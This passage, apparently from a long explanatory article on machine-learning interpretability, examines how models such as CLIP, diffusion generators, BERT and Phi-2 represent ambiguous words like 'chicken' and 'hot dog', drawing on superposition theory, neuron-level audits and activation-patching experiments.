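| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
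| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When 30% of the examples are birds, the text vector is much closer to the dishes. At 10%, its similarity to a live bird is 0.30, not far above the 0.20 of a word that never refers to the bird. A photograph of a hen could then easily be closer to the text "duck" or "farmyard" than to "chicken".

The mismatched pairs would change these numbers because they push t away from the images that belong to other captions. If a typical batch contains many images of other dishes and few of other birds, they push t away from dishes in general, and the balance moves back towards the bird. The exact weights are therefore unlikely to hold in a real model, but a single vector that has to be close to both kinds of image will still be a compromise between them.

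The calculation also applies only to captions that leave the sense open. CLIP's text encoder can give "roast chicken with potatoes" and "a chicken in the yard" quite different vectors, so the compromise matters most for bare labels such as "chicken".

A captioning model has one input vector for the token "chicken" and one row for it in the unembedding matrix, though it has no single vector for a whole caption. Training adjusts both the input vector and the row on all uses of the token, so the animal and food senses share one vector at the input and another at the output. Only the layers in between can use the context to separate the senses.

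### Choosing the picture that fits

If text vectors lean towards the common sense of a word, a model like CLIP should pick a picture of the common sense when the text uses the rare one. Visual word sense disambiguation tests for this. The model gets a short phrase that contains an ambiguous word, such as "bank erosion", and has to choose the one image out of ten that fits. The usual test set comes from a competition at the 2023 SemEval workshop and has 463 English examples.

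*OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (Dadas, 2023) describes a CLIP-based system that came third of 54 teams, and it reports this mistake. CLIP was biased towards the more common senses, and sometimes still chose the common sense after the system had added several phrases that pointed to the right one. Dadas also observed that CLIP tends to favour images with writing in them. For "blue mood", its first choice was a picture of the word "blue" on a blue background, so not every error in this task comes from mixed senses.

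Two papers from February 2026 give the current range of results. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance of plain CLIP and of a version that averages over many wordings of the phrase and many altered copies of each image. *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reviews the published systems, the best of which combines several models with a large language model.

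| System | Accuracy on the English test set |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| Plain CLIP (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 58.1% |
| CLIP with more wordings and image copies (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 62.2% |
| A larger CLIP alone (Dadas) | 68.0% |
| The same CLIP with dictionaries and Wikipedia (Dadas) | 78.0% |
| Best English entry in the 2023 competition | 84.0% |
| Best system in the review (Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka) | 92.0% |

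Most of plain CLIP's errors are thus avoidable, and better text can prevent many of them. In tests by Bhattacharya and colleagues, adding only more wordings raised accuracy to 62.5%, while adding only more copies of the images did not raise it.

In Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka's tests, plain CLIP scored 73.2% on the competition's training examples and 58.1% on the test examples. They had not trained it on either set, so the gap must come from the examples. They report that the training examples mostly contain words with one sense and the test examples mostly words with several. Ambiguity may therefore account for much of the 15-point drop, although the two sets could also differ in other ways.

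A model can achieve high accuracy without understanding the ambiguous word. In "bank erosion", the word "erosion" may be enough to find the right picture. The benchmark *SAGE* (Kwon, DG and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with verbs such as "serve", which can mean providing food or putting a ball into play. With the original pairs of captions and photographs, CLIP, Gemma3-12B and GPT-5.6-Sol all chose correctly in 91–92% of cases. Replacing the verb with "doing something" hardly changed this, so the other words in the caption were enough.

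The researchers then replaced the correct photograph with one showing the same sense of the verb in a different scene. CLIP's accuracy fell to 43.7%, Gemma's to 59.3% and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 74.3%. When they also removed the verb, all three scored about 41%. The verb's meaning therefore added 33 points to GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy and only 3.4 points to CLIP's. Kwon and colleagues did not run this test on nouns, and none of these studies reports separate results for edible animals. A version for "chicken" would need captions and photographs connected only by the word's sense.

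### Both senses in one picture

Image generators show a mixed text vector more directly, because they turn it into a picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an encoding of the prompt. In 2022, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg noticed that the generator DALL-E 2 sometimes draws two senses of a word at once. For example, a prompt for a bat may produce both the animal and the sports equipment. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, looked for the cause in Stable Diffusion, a smaller generator that encodes its prompts with CLIP.

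In their first experiment, they encoded two prompts separately, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the generator the average of the two encodings. They generated 30 images for each of nine pairs. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. The number of images showing both ranged from 5 of 30 for "bear" and "hat" to 22 of 30 for "cat" and "tree".

The 41.5% covers only pairs for which White and Cotterell had already seen both things appear. The experiment therefore shows that a sum of two encodings can lead to a picture of both things, but not how often this happens for arbitrary pairs. Averaging the encodings of "cat" and "dog" instead gave a hybrid creature, and averaging those of a completely black cat and a completely white cat gave a cat with both colours.

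The second experiment used words with two senses. For each of six words, White and Cotterell wrote sets of three similar sentences. One left the sense open ("a bat in a box"), and the other two suggested one sense each ("a vampire bat in a cave", "a baseball bat in a locker"). From CLIP's vectors for "bat" in these sentences they calculated a vector v₁ for the first sense and v₂ for the second. To push a new prompt towards the second sense, they replaced the vector v of the ambiguous word with

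v′ = v − P v + u₂.

P v is the part of v that lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂. The vector u₂ is v₂ without its component along v₁, stretched back to the length of v₂. The edit thus removes whatever v contained of either sense and inserts the desired one. They tried it on 14 prompts, with 30 images for each version. Added up over the prompts, the counts are:

| Encoding | First sense only | Second sense only | Both | Neither |
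|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 212 | 169 | 26 | 13 |
| Edited towards the first sense | 369 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Edited towards the second sense | 24 | 359 | 19 | 18 |

The edit works well and even produced senses that had not appeared before. All 30 unedited images for the prompt "a bat" showed the animal. After the edit, 24 of 30 images showed sports equipment, and eight of those also showed the animal.

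White and Cotterell conclude that CLIP's vector for an ambiguous word contains a sum of its senses. Their results support this less firmly than it seems. The edit shows that the direction u₂ controls what the generator draws, but because the edit inserts u₂ itself, it could succeed even if the original vector had contained nothing of the second sense. They also report that vectors from the ambiguous sentences tended to have negative inner products with both sense directions. They had constructed each direction to be nearly at right angles to the other sense, so a sum with positive weights should have given positive inner products with both. A component shared by all the ambiguous sentences might explain the negative values, but the simplest version of the weighted sum does not.

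### How often the senses appear together

Only 26 of the 420 unedited images above showed both senses, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts partly because they had seen both senses appear. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 homonyms as one-word prompts to 11 image generators and made 50 images per word with each generator. More than 1,400 people judged which senses the images showed, and about 5% of the images contained two senses.

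The rate was 59.5% for "heel" and 57.4% for "diamond", but 12.1% for "seal", 2.5% for "crane" and 0% for "plant". Some of the high rates may have little to do with mixed vectors, because one picture can show both senses. A picture of a high-heeled shoe on a foot shows two kinds of heel, and a cut diamond can be diamond-shaped.

The generator usually draws only one sense of a word. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 senses of 17 English words by translating unambiguous Russian words into these English words and giving the translations to a generator. Half of the images showed a sense that the Russian word does not have. This is close to the 54% (20 of 37) that a generator would get wrong if it always drew the same sense of each English word. When a language model first expanded the Russian word into a longer description, the share of wrong senses fell to 22%.

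No one has measured the rate for edible animals. Kaskov and colleagues left out words whose senses are too close to tell apart in a picture, and their list includes neither "chicken" nor "lamb". The results for "cat" and "dog" suggest that related senses might blend into one odd object more often than they appear side by side, but this is a guess.

### What a mixed picture reveals about neurons

A picture that shows both senses of a word is good evidence that both were available to the generator. The evidence is strongest when the prompt is a single word, because in a longer prompt another word may have introduced the second sense. For example, if the prompt is "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave", the word "cave" alone could explain an animal bat in the picture.

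White and Cotterell explain why both senses can remain through the end of generation. A program translating into French has to choose one, because French has different words for the two kinds of bat, and once it has written one word the other is very unlikely to follow. A diffusion model never has to choose. Neither does a captioning model when it writes "chicken", since the same token is correct for the hen and for the roast.

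None of this shows that any neuron responds to both senses. In a two-dimensional space where "animal" is (1, 0) and "sports equipment" is (0, 1), the vector for "bat" could be (0.5, 0.5). If one neuron measures the first coordinate and another measures the second, both are active, and a generator that receives their outputs may draw both things. Yet each neuron responds to a single concept, and the space has enough dimensions for the two. Conversely, a neuron could respond to both live chickens and roast chicken in a model that never draws the two together, because the outputs of other neurons indicate which one the prompt is about.

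Two cleanly separate objects in an image may be a sign that the word's senses have separate directions. White and Cotterell suggest that "dog" and "lake" can both appear because their encodings are close to orthogonal, while "cat" and "dog" merge into a hybrid because theirs overlap. They also suspect that a model with little capacity would drop the less likely sense, so a shortage of dimensions would produce fewer double images. Consistent with this, DALL-E 2 is larger than Stable Diffusion and produced more of them. But Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between the size of their 11 generators and the rate of double images. The generators also differ in other ways, so this does not refute the idea, but it leaves little reason to use double images as a measure of how short of dimensions a model is.

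## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

A shortage of dimensions is easiest to study in a network small enough to draw. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on artificial data. They chose the number of features, which nobody knows for a real model, so they could tell when a network had fewer dimensions than features.

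### The toy model

Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity of the features, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. One number might stand for how strongly "animal" is present and another for "food". The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to restore it:

h = W x,
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b).

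The matrix W has a column Wᵢ for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures h along each of these directions. The vector b adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were active in every input, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at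 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

The reason lies in how the loss treats overlap. For the version without the ReLU, it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length one. The second is the interference, which grows as the directions overlap, and here every overlap costs something. With the ReLU and a single fully active feature, the interference becomes

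Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

If the constants in b are 0, two features with a negative inner product can now share a dimension without adding error, as long as they are never active together. Sparse features are rarely active together, so sharing a dimension adds little error on average.

### Three features in a plane

Take three features, "animal", "food" and "vehicle", and only two dimensions. Let their directions be

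animal = (1, 0), food = (−0.5, 0.87), vehicle = (−0.5, −0.87),

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The directions are 120° apart, and any two have an inner product of −0.5. With b = 0, the network gives these results:

| Active features | Hidden state h | Readouts before the ReLU (animal, food, vehicle) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Animal and food | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
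| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When "animal" is active alone, the food readout is −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the two directions overlap. When both features are active, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 for each instead of 1.

The hidden state in the second row still contains both features at full strength, so the loss comes from the simple readout. Fitting non-negative weights to all three directions together, as Semi-NMF does, and choosing the solution with the smallest total gives weights of 1, 1 and 0. In the third row, the hidden state itself has lost the information, because it is the same as for an empty input.

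Whether the triangle is worth these errors depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, is active with probability p independently of the others, and matters equally. If the network drops "vehicle", it makes an error of 1 whenever a vehicle is present, so the expected error is p. If it gives "animal" its own dimension and puts "food" and "vehicle" in opposite directions, those two cancel when both are present. This produces an error of 2 with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². The triangle has an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p).

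| Probability that a feature is active (p) | Drop "vehicle" | Opposite pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.32** | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.020 | **0.017** |

As the features become rarer, the best arrangement (in bold) changes from dropping a feature to an opposite pair and then to the triangle. Training can also adjust b and the lengths of the directions, which moves the points where the best arrangement changes. Elhage and colleagues found that the switches between arrangements happen abruptly.

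They also defined how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features use up exactly two dimensions. In an opposite pair it is 1/2. Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions produced many features at just such fractions, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

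### Features that occur together

The table's figures are for independent features. In general, the expected error of an opposite pair is 2q, where q is the probability that both members are active. Two independent features that are each present in 30% of inputs coincide in 9% of them, so the error is 0.18. For two features that are equally common but coincide in only 0.1% of inputs, the error is 0.002, so they can share a dimension with little loss.

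Networks learn this solution in training. When Elhage and colleagues made two features mutually exclusive, the network usually put them in opposite directions. When two features always occurred together, as fur and ears might in pictures of animals, the network put them at right angles if there was enough room. With less room it placed them side by side, and with still less it merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2, which records that the pair is present but not how the two features differ.

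In a larger network with two sets of ten features and only ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, but features from different sets overlapped. A researcher who looked only at inputs from one set would have seen hardly any superposition. The "dog" dictionary that Parekh and colleagues built also covers only a small part of a model's inputs. Long hair and black fur can occur on the same dog, so their directions may well be nearly at right angles even in a model with fewer dimensions than features. A hot dog has neither, so the directions for its features could overlap with theirs.

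### A prediction for animals and food

Live animals and food seldom appear in the same photograph, and even less often in the same image patch. If a vision-language model is short of dimensions, "animal" and "food" are therefore good candidates for sharing one, and their directions should have a negative inner product. This prediction comes from the toy model and not from measurement.

In a real model, the overlap would probably be much smaller in size than −0.5. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large space can store many extra features with little interference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, or 0.016, so one active feature barely disturbs another. A hundred active features at random angles would together cause a disturbance of about 10/64, or 0.16, so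 interference is more likely to come from many small overlaps than from one large one.

The prediction is harder to apply when two senses share a word. The input vector for "chicken" is roughly a weighted sum of its senses, so in the first layers both features are active whenever the word occurs, and features that occur together should be at right angles. In later layers, context has usually determined the sense and only one feature should be active, which again favors opposite directions. The toy model has no such sequence of layers, so it can't be used to predict which arrangement will result.

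The word can also hide the effect from anyone who measures it. Suppose the state for a hen is c + a and the state for a roast is c + f, where c is a component that belongs to the word "chicken" and stands at right angles to both a and f. If all three have length one and a · f = −0.5, the cosine of the two states is

(1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

The states look mildly similar even though the sense features point away from each other. Parekh and colleagues' 20 concept vectors for "dog" could provide a first check, but only after subtracting what all the "dog" states share.

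If "dog" means a sausage in few of a model's training examples, its food sense should be more likely than its animal sense to share a direction or get none. In the toy model, superposition starts with the less important features, and one feature that becomes sparse enough loses its direction altogether. In one experiment with five features, this happened when a feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. However, the hot-dog component suggests that the captioning model did keep the food sense.

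### Units in CLIP that respond to several shapes

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for superposition in CLIP's image encoder. They made 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes, with 16 features in all: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. Dividing the counts by their total gives the unit's affinity aᵢ for feature i, and the entropy

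−Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

is low if a few features dominate.

Many of the selective units still responded to more than one feature. One in the 16th layer was most active for circles, squares and the colour pink. In pictures of single objects, it was active when one of these features was present and mostly inactive for a triangle. This is good evidence that the unit responds to several features. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues take it as proof of superposition, but the pictures vary in only 16 features, which would fit without overlap into the 1,024 units in each layer of the encoder. CLIP surely represents many other features, but the study did not count them.

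The choice of units weakens the result further. The study recorded the output of the second matrix in each MLP, after the nonlinear function, so the 24,576 numbers are coordinates of what the MLP adds to the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up with individual units only where something makes those units special, such as a nonlinear function applied to each one separately. Features at right angles to each other could look mixed in these coordinates just because they are rotated relative to the coordinate axes, as with the neuron in the background section that added the animal and food coordinates.

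Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then asked whether shared units cause recognition errors. For each pair of features, they added up the two affinities over the 1,000 most selective units. Pairs with higher totals lay closer together in CLIP's output space and were easier to confuse, though they call the correlation weak. But the total measures how common the two features are among selective units, whether or not they occur in the same ones. If one unit responds only to circles and another only to squares, the pair scores 1 + 1 = 2. The pair also scores 2 if both units respond half to circles and half to squares.

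### Concept vectors that overlap

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) show a stronger link between geometry and errors in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, three models that write text about images. They got their most reliable concept vectors by averaging the visual tokens of pictures that show a concept, subtracting the average over all pictures, and scaling the result to length one. To check that the models use these vectors, they replaced the component for one colour with that for another in the visual tokens of a real photograph. The models then reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases.

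Savietto and colleagues made vectors for 36 objects, such as a red square or a purple heart, and asked the models whether a particular object was present in pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes. For each picture, they computed the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any other object's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Similar objects made the models miss targets that were there and report ones that were not.

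These correlations are between averages over groups of trials, which usually makes them higher than correlations between single trials. Crowding may also explain part of the trend, because a crowded picture is more likely to contain a close match. Still, the relationship is hard to dismiss as an accident of the measurement, because the vectors came from pictures of single objects and predicted errors in a different task.

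The objects' vectors overlap because the objects share parts, not because the models lack dimensions. The models' hidden states have between 3,584 and 4,096 dimensions, more than enough for 36 perpendicular vectors. If the vector for a red square is the sum of perpendicular "red" and "square" directions, its cosine with the vector for a red circle is 0.5, however many dimensions the model has. Savietto and colleagues found this pattern, with pairs that shared a colour or shape clearly more similar than pairs that shared neither. They attribute the errors to this reuse of components and the compression that comes with it.

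In Savietto and colleagues' measurements of 100 hues, similarity fell with distance around the colour wheel, then rose again for quite different hues. This pattern may be a sign of limited capacity. They think it may reflect a finite resolution, but they did not compare the number of features with the number of dimensions.

For "chicken", the reuse of components would predict the opposite of what superposition does. The vectors for a hen and a roast chicken would overlap positively if both contained a component for "chicken", even in a model with dimensions to spare. Training the same model with different numbers of dimensions could distinguish the two explanations, since extra dimensions should reduce overlap caused by crowding but not overlap caused by a shared component.

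### Two features on one neuron by chance

Neurons can also become mixed by accident. Suppose a layer has m neurons and needs to represent only n features, with n well below m. Training starts from random weights, so each feature will by chance activate some neuron slightly more than the others. If training strengthens whatever was strongest at the start, each feature ends up on its own favorite neuron, and nothing prevents two features from having the same favorite. The expected number of such pairs is

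n(n − 1) / (2m).

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. This is called incidental polysemanticity, and it can occur without a shortage of dimensions.

If chance determined which features share a neuron, some pairs would probably do so, but any particular pair would be unlikely to. In the example, "live chicken" and "roast chicken" would have a one in a thousand chance of sharing a neuron. Retraining from different random weights would also produce different pairs each time. In the toy model, by contrast, the features that share a dimension depend on which features occur together, and Elhage and colleagues point out that different networks should then group the same features. If repeated training runs each produced a neuron that mixed the animal and food senses, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

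### How mixed are neurons?

In late 2026 several studies argued that mixed neurons are much rarer than most researchers had assumed. The boldest is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped propose superposition to explain mixed neurons, partly because a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the two share a V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds to both sausages and dachshunds might detect long brown objects.

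Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories but did not mix more unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for different kinds. This is the best evidence in the dispute against the view that mixing comes simply from a shortage of neurons, because the experiment varies network size directly.

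Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An earlier project of his found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% and 1.7% figures are not comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the earlier project. Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines it too loosely.

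What the audit can reveal about "chicken" depends on that definition. Cammarata describes neurons that start detecting related things during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron for live chickens could extend to roast chicken in the same way, and the audit might count it as having one job or two related ones. The audit also counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so it would record two clean poles for a neuron that was positive for animals and negative for food. The toy model favors this arrangement for features that never coincide.

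In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by the other parts of the network that cause and use them. Most neurons had only one group or a single dominant one, although some were truly polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the MLP layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model's performance depended mostly on strong activations.

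In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. By this standard, a neuron that adds "chicken" after both a farmyard scene and a recipe would also appear to contribute a single concept, but it would remain unclear whether the neuron represents a shared meaning or only a shared word.

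Features can be in superposition in the hidden state even when individual neurons respond to only one meaning each. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and each neuron adds its own vector to a hidden state of only 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons in a layer each had a different meaning, that layer alone would write 4,480 features into 1,600 dimensions. Some of these neurons surely duplicate each other, but the features would outnumber the dimensions even if almost two-thirds were duplicates. The directions for "animal" and "food" could therefore overlap in the hidden state while separate neurons respond to each.

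It is uncertain how far the neuron results extend to vision-language models. InceptionV1 takes only images, while Qwen3-32B, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct take only text. Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions on passages of text. DePALM leaves its language model unchanged, so the neurons respond to text as before, but they also receive visual tokens, which were absent from the model's text training. A neuron with one clear function in text could have a different one when the input is a photograph of a roast.

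## How context separates the senses inside the language model

A language model starts with the same input vector for "chicken" in every sentence, so its layers have to separate the senses by adding information from the surrounding words. An early measurement of this separation for animal and meat words used BERT, a language model that processes all the words of a sentence at once.

### "Chicken" and "lamb" in BERT

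In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) studied 28 English nouns, including "lamb", "chicken", "pheasant" and "seagull". They used short sentences that each made one sense clear without naming it. Paid raters judged how similar a word's meaning was in two of these sentences, and the researchers compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors for the word.

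| Two uses of a word | Human rating (0 to 1) | Cosine in BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.64 |

BERT ranks pairs with identical senses, related senses and unrelated meanings in the same order as the raters, but it places related senses almost as close together as identical ones. Over all pairs, the correlation between ratings and cosines was 0.69. Haber and Poesio point out that including unrelated meanings makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Averaging the static vectors of the words in each sentence gave a correlation of only 0.21.

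They then grouped each word's vectors with a clustering method that sets the number of groups automatically. The method consistently separated animal uses from meat uses, and it also separated "lunch" as food from "lunch" as an event. It consistently failed for words like "beer", which can mean the drink or a glass of it. A small difference in cosine can therefore be regular enough to separate two senses. However, the evidence for animals and meat comes from only four words, and the method often split a single sense into several groups.

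The shift from animal to meat is also partly shared across words. In *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy*, Li and Armstrong asked whether the shift from "chicken" the animal to "chicken" the meat matches the same shift for "lobster". They found that BERT's vectors reflect shared structure, though how much depends on the type of shift. In *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025) write that regular polysemy is largely unaddressed in research on large language models.

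Haber and Poesio also tried GPT-2 but had to drop it. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and their sentences all began with "The" and the noun, so its vector for "chicken" was the same in every sentence. The language models inside DePALM and LLaVA also process text from left to right. When such a model processes "The chicken pecked at the seeds", its state at "chicken" cannot reflect the pecking, and the animal sense can only appear at later words. The state at "chicken" can have a definite sense only if a clue comes before it, as the image does in a captioning model.

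### Subtracting one prompt from another

In "hot dog", the clue to the meaning comes before "dog", so a model that reads left to right can use it when it processes that word. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) traces the phrase through Phi-2, a text-only model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow".

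Multiplying a hidden state by the unembedding, as Parekh and colleagues did with their concept vectors, is not enough here. In Phi-2's middle layers, it gives both prompts much the same words, such as "not" and "more", which would fit almost any sentence. Tuomi therefore subtracts the two states first:

Δh(l) = h_hot(l) − h_cold(l),
scores(l) = W_U Δh(l),

where l is the layer and W_U is the unembedding. Anything the two states share cancels out. The tokens with the highest scores go with the hot dog and those with the lowest scores go with the cold dog. At the word "was", the top tokens from layer 8 onwards are about food, such as "fried" and "delicious". By layer 20 the bottom ones are about animals, such as "grooming" and "Paw".

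The difference between two states can be hard to interpret. Suppose the hot-dog state is c + f and the cold-dog state is c + a, where c is what they share, f is the food sense and a is the animal sense. Subtracting the second from the first gives f − a. The word "delicious" can score highly on this difference because it points along f or because it points away from a, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

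The two prompts also have to match closely. Tuomi uses pairs of the same length and reads them at a word they share. When one prompt began with "The" and the other with "the", the best food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12, because the model's state at the first token is unusually large and any difference there spreads.

### From "hot" to "dog" to "was"

Tuomi's trace has three steps, with layers counted from 0.

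1. In layer 0, attention copies information about "hot" to the position of "dog". At layer 1, the difference at "dog" gives temperature words such as "molten".
2. In layer 4, the MLP at "dog" writes the food reading. "Fried" appears in the MLP's contribution but not in that of attention, and the MLP's contribution to the difference is about five times as long (20.0 against 3.8).
3. In layer 5, one attention head carries the food reading on to "was". A head is one of several parallel units that make up a layer's attention. This one, number 19, gives "dog" 91% of its attention and writes words such as "cooked" and "eaten".

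Tuomi tested this account with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run and lets the model continue. Tuomi replaced states in the hot-dog prompt with the matching states from the cold-dog prompt, at one position and one layer at a time.

| Replaced state | Layer | Probability that the next token is about food | What the continuation describes |
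|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | Spicy food |
| "hot" | 2 | 0.13 | Food that has not cooled down |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.00 | An animal out of breath |
| "dog" | 8 | 0.02 | Unclear (something that children prefer) |
| "dog" | 20 | 0.13 | Spicy food again |
| "was" | 2 | 0.16 | Food that costs more than a hamburger |
| "was" | 12 | 0.06 | Food going into an oven |
| "was" | 20 | 0.00 | An animal that feels cold |

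The results support the order of the steps. Replacing "hot" at layer 2 has little effect, since "dog" already contains the information. Replacing "dog" destroys the food reading in early layers but not at layer 20, while replacing "was" destroys it only at layer 20. The food reading therefore moves from "dog" to "was" somewhere between the early layers and layer 20.

The patching results give less support to the exact layers. Replacing "dog" at layer 8 reduces the probability of food from 0.16 to 0.02, but it should have little effect if head 19 had finished the transfer in layer 5. Other heads must still be taking information from "dog" after layer 8. Head 19 also gives "dog" 74% of its attention in the cold-dog prompt, so its attention is not specific to food. Its share of the transfer is unknown because Tuomi patched whole states and not this head.

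The second step is also weaker evidence than the word "fried" suggests, because with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, some token will resemble even a random vector. Tuomi calculates that a token's direction must account for more than 0.89% of the squared length of the difference to stand out from chance. "Fried" accounts for only 0.6% at "dog", while "delicious" reaches 1.9% at "was" by layer 24. Patching is better evidence that "dog" holds the food reading, because it does not depend on resemblance to any token.

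Many neurons in Phi-2 contribute to the food reading of "hot dog". The ten neurons in the layer-4 MLP that push hardest towards food supply only about 10% of the MLP's contribution in that direction, and hundreds of others supply the rest. Some neurons promote words such as "cooked", and others suppress words such as "puppies". Looking for a single "hot dog" neuron would therefore miss most of the computation, even if every neuron involved had a clear meaning.

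### More edible and less of a pet

The difference between a hot dog and a cold dog could involve several properties at once. Tuomi built a direction for each of three candidates by averaging states from prompts of the form "The … was":

edibility = average for foods (steak, burger) − average for objects (rock, chair),
petness = average for pets (puppy, kitten) − average for the same objects,
temperature = average for hot things (hot soup) − average for cold things (cold soup).

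The difference between the two prompts extends along all three. At layer 20 it measures +21 on edibility, −20 on petness and +15 on temperature. To find out which of them affect the output, Tuomi moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along one or more of these directions and measured the food share,

P(food) / (P(food) + P(animal)),

for the next token. The share is 0.00 for the unchanged cold-dog prompt and 1.00 for the hot-dog prompt.

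| Layer | Add edibility | Remove petness | Change temperature | Add edibility and remove petness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Temperature has no effect, which makes sense because a hot dog is still food when it is cold. At layer 20, the model switches to the food sense only if the state moves both toward "edible" and away from "pet".

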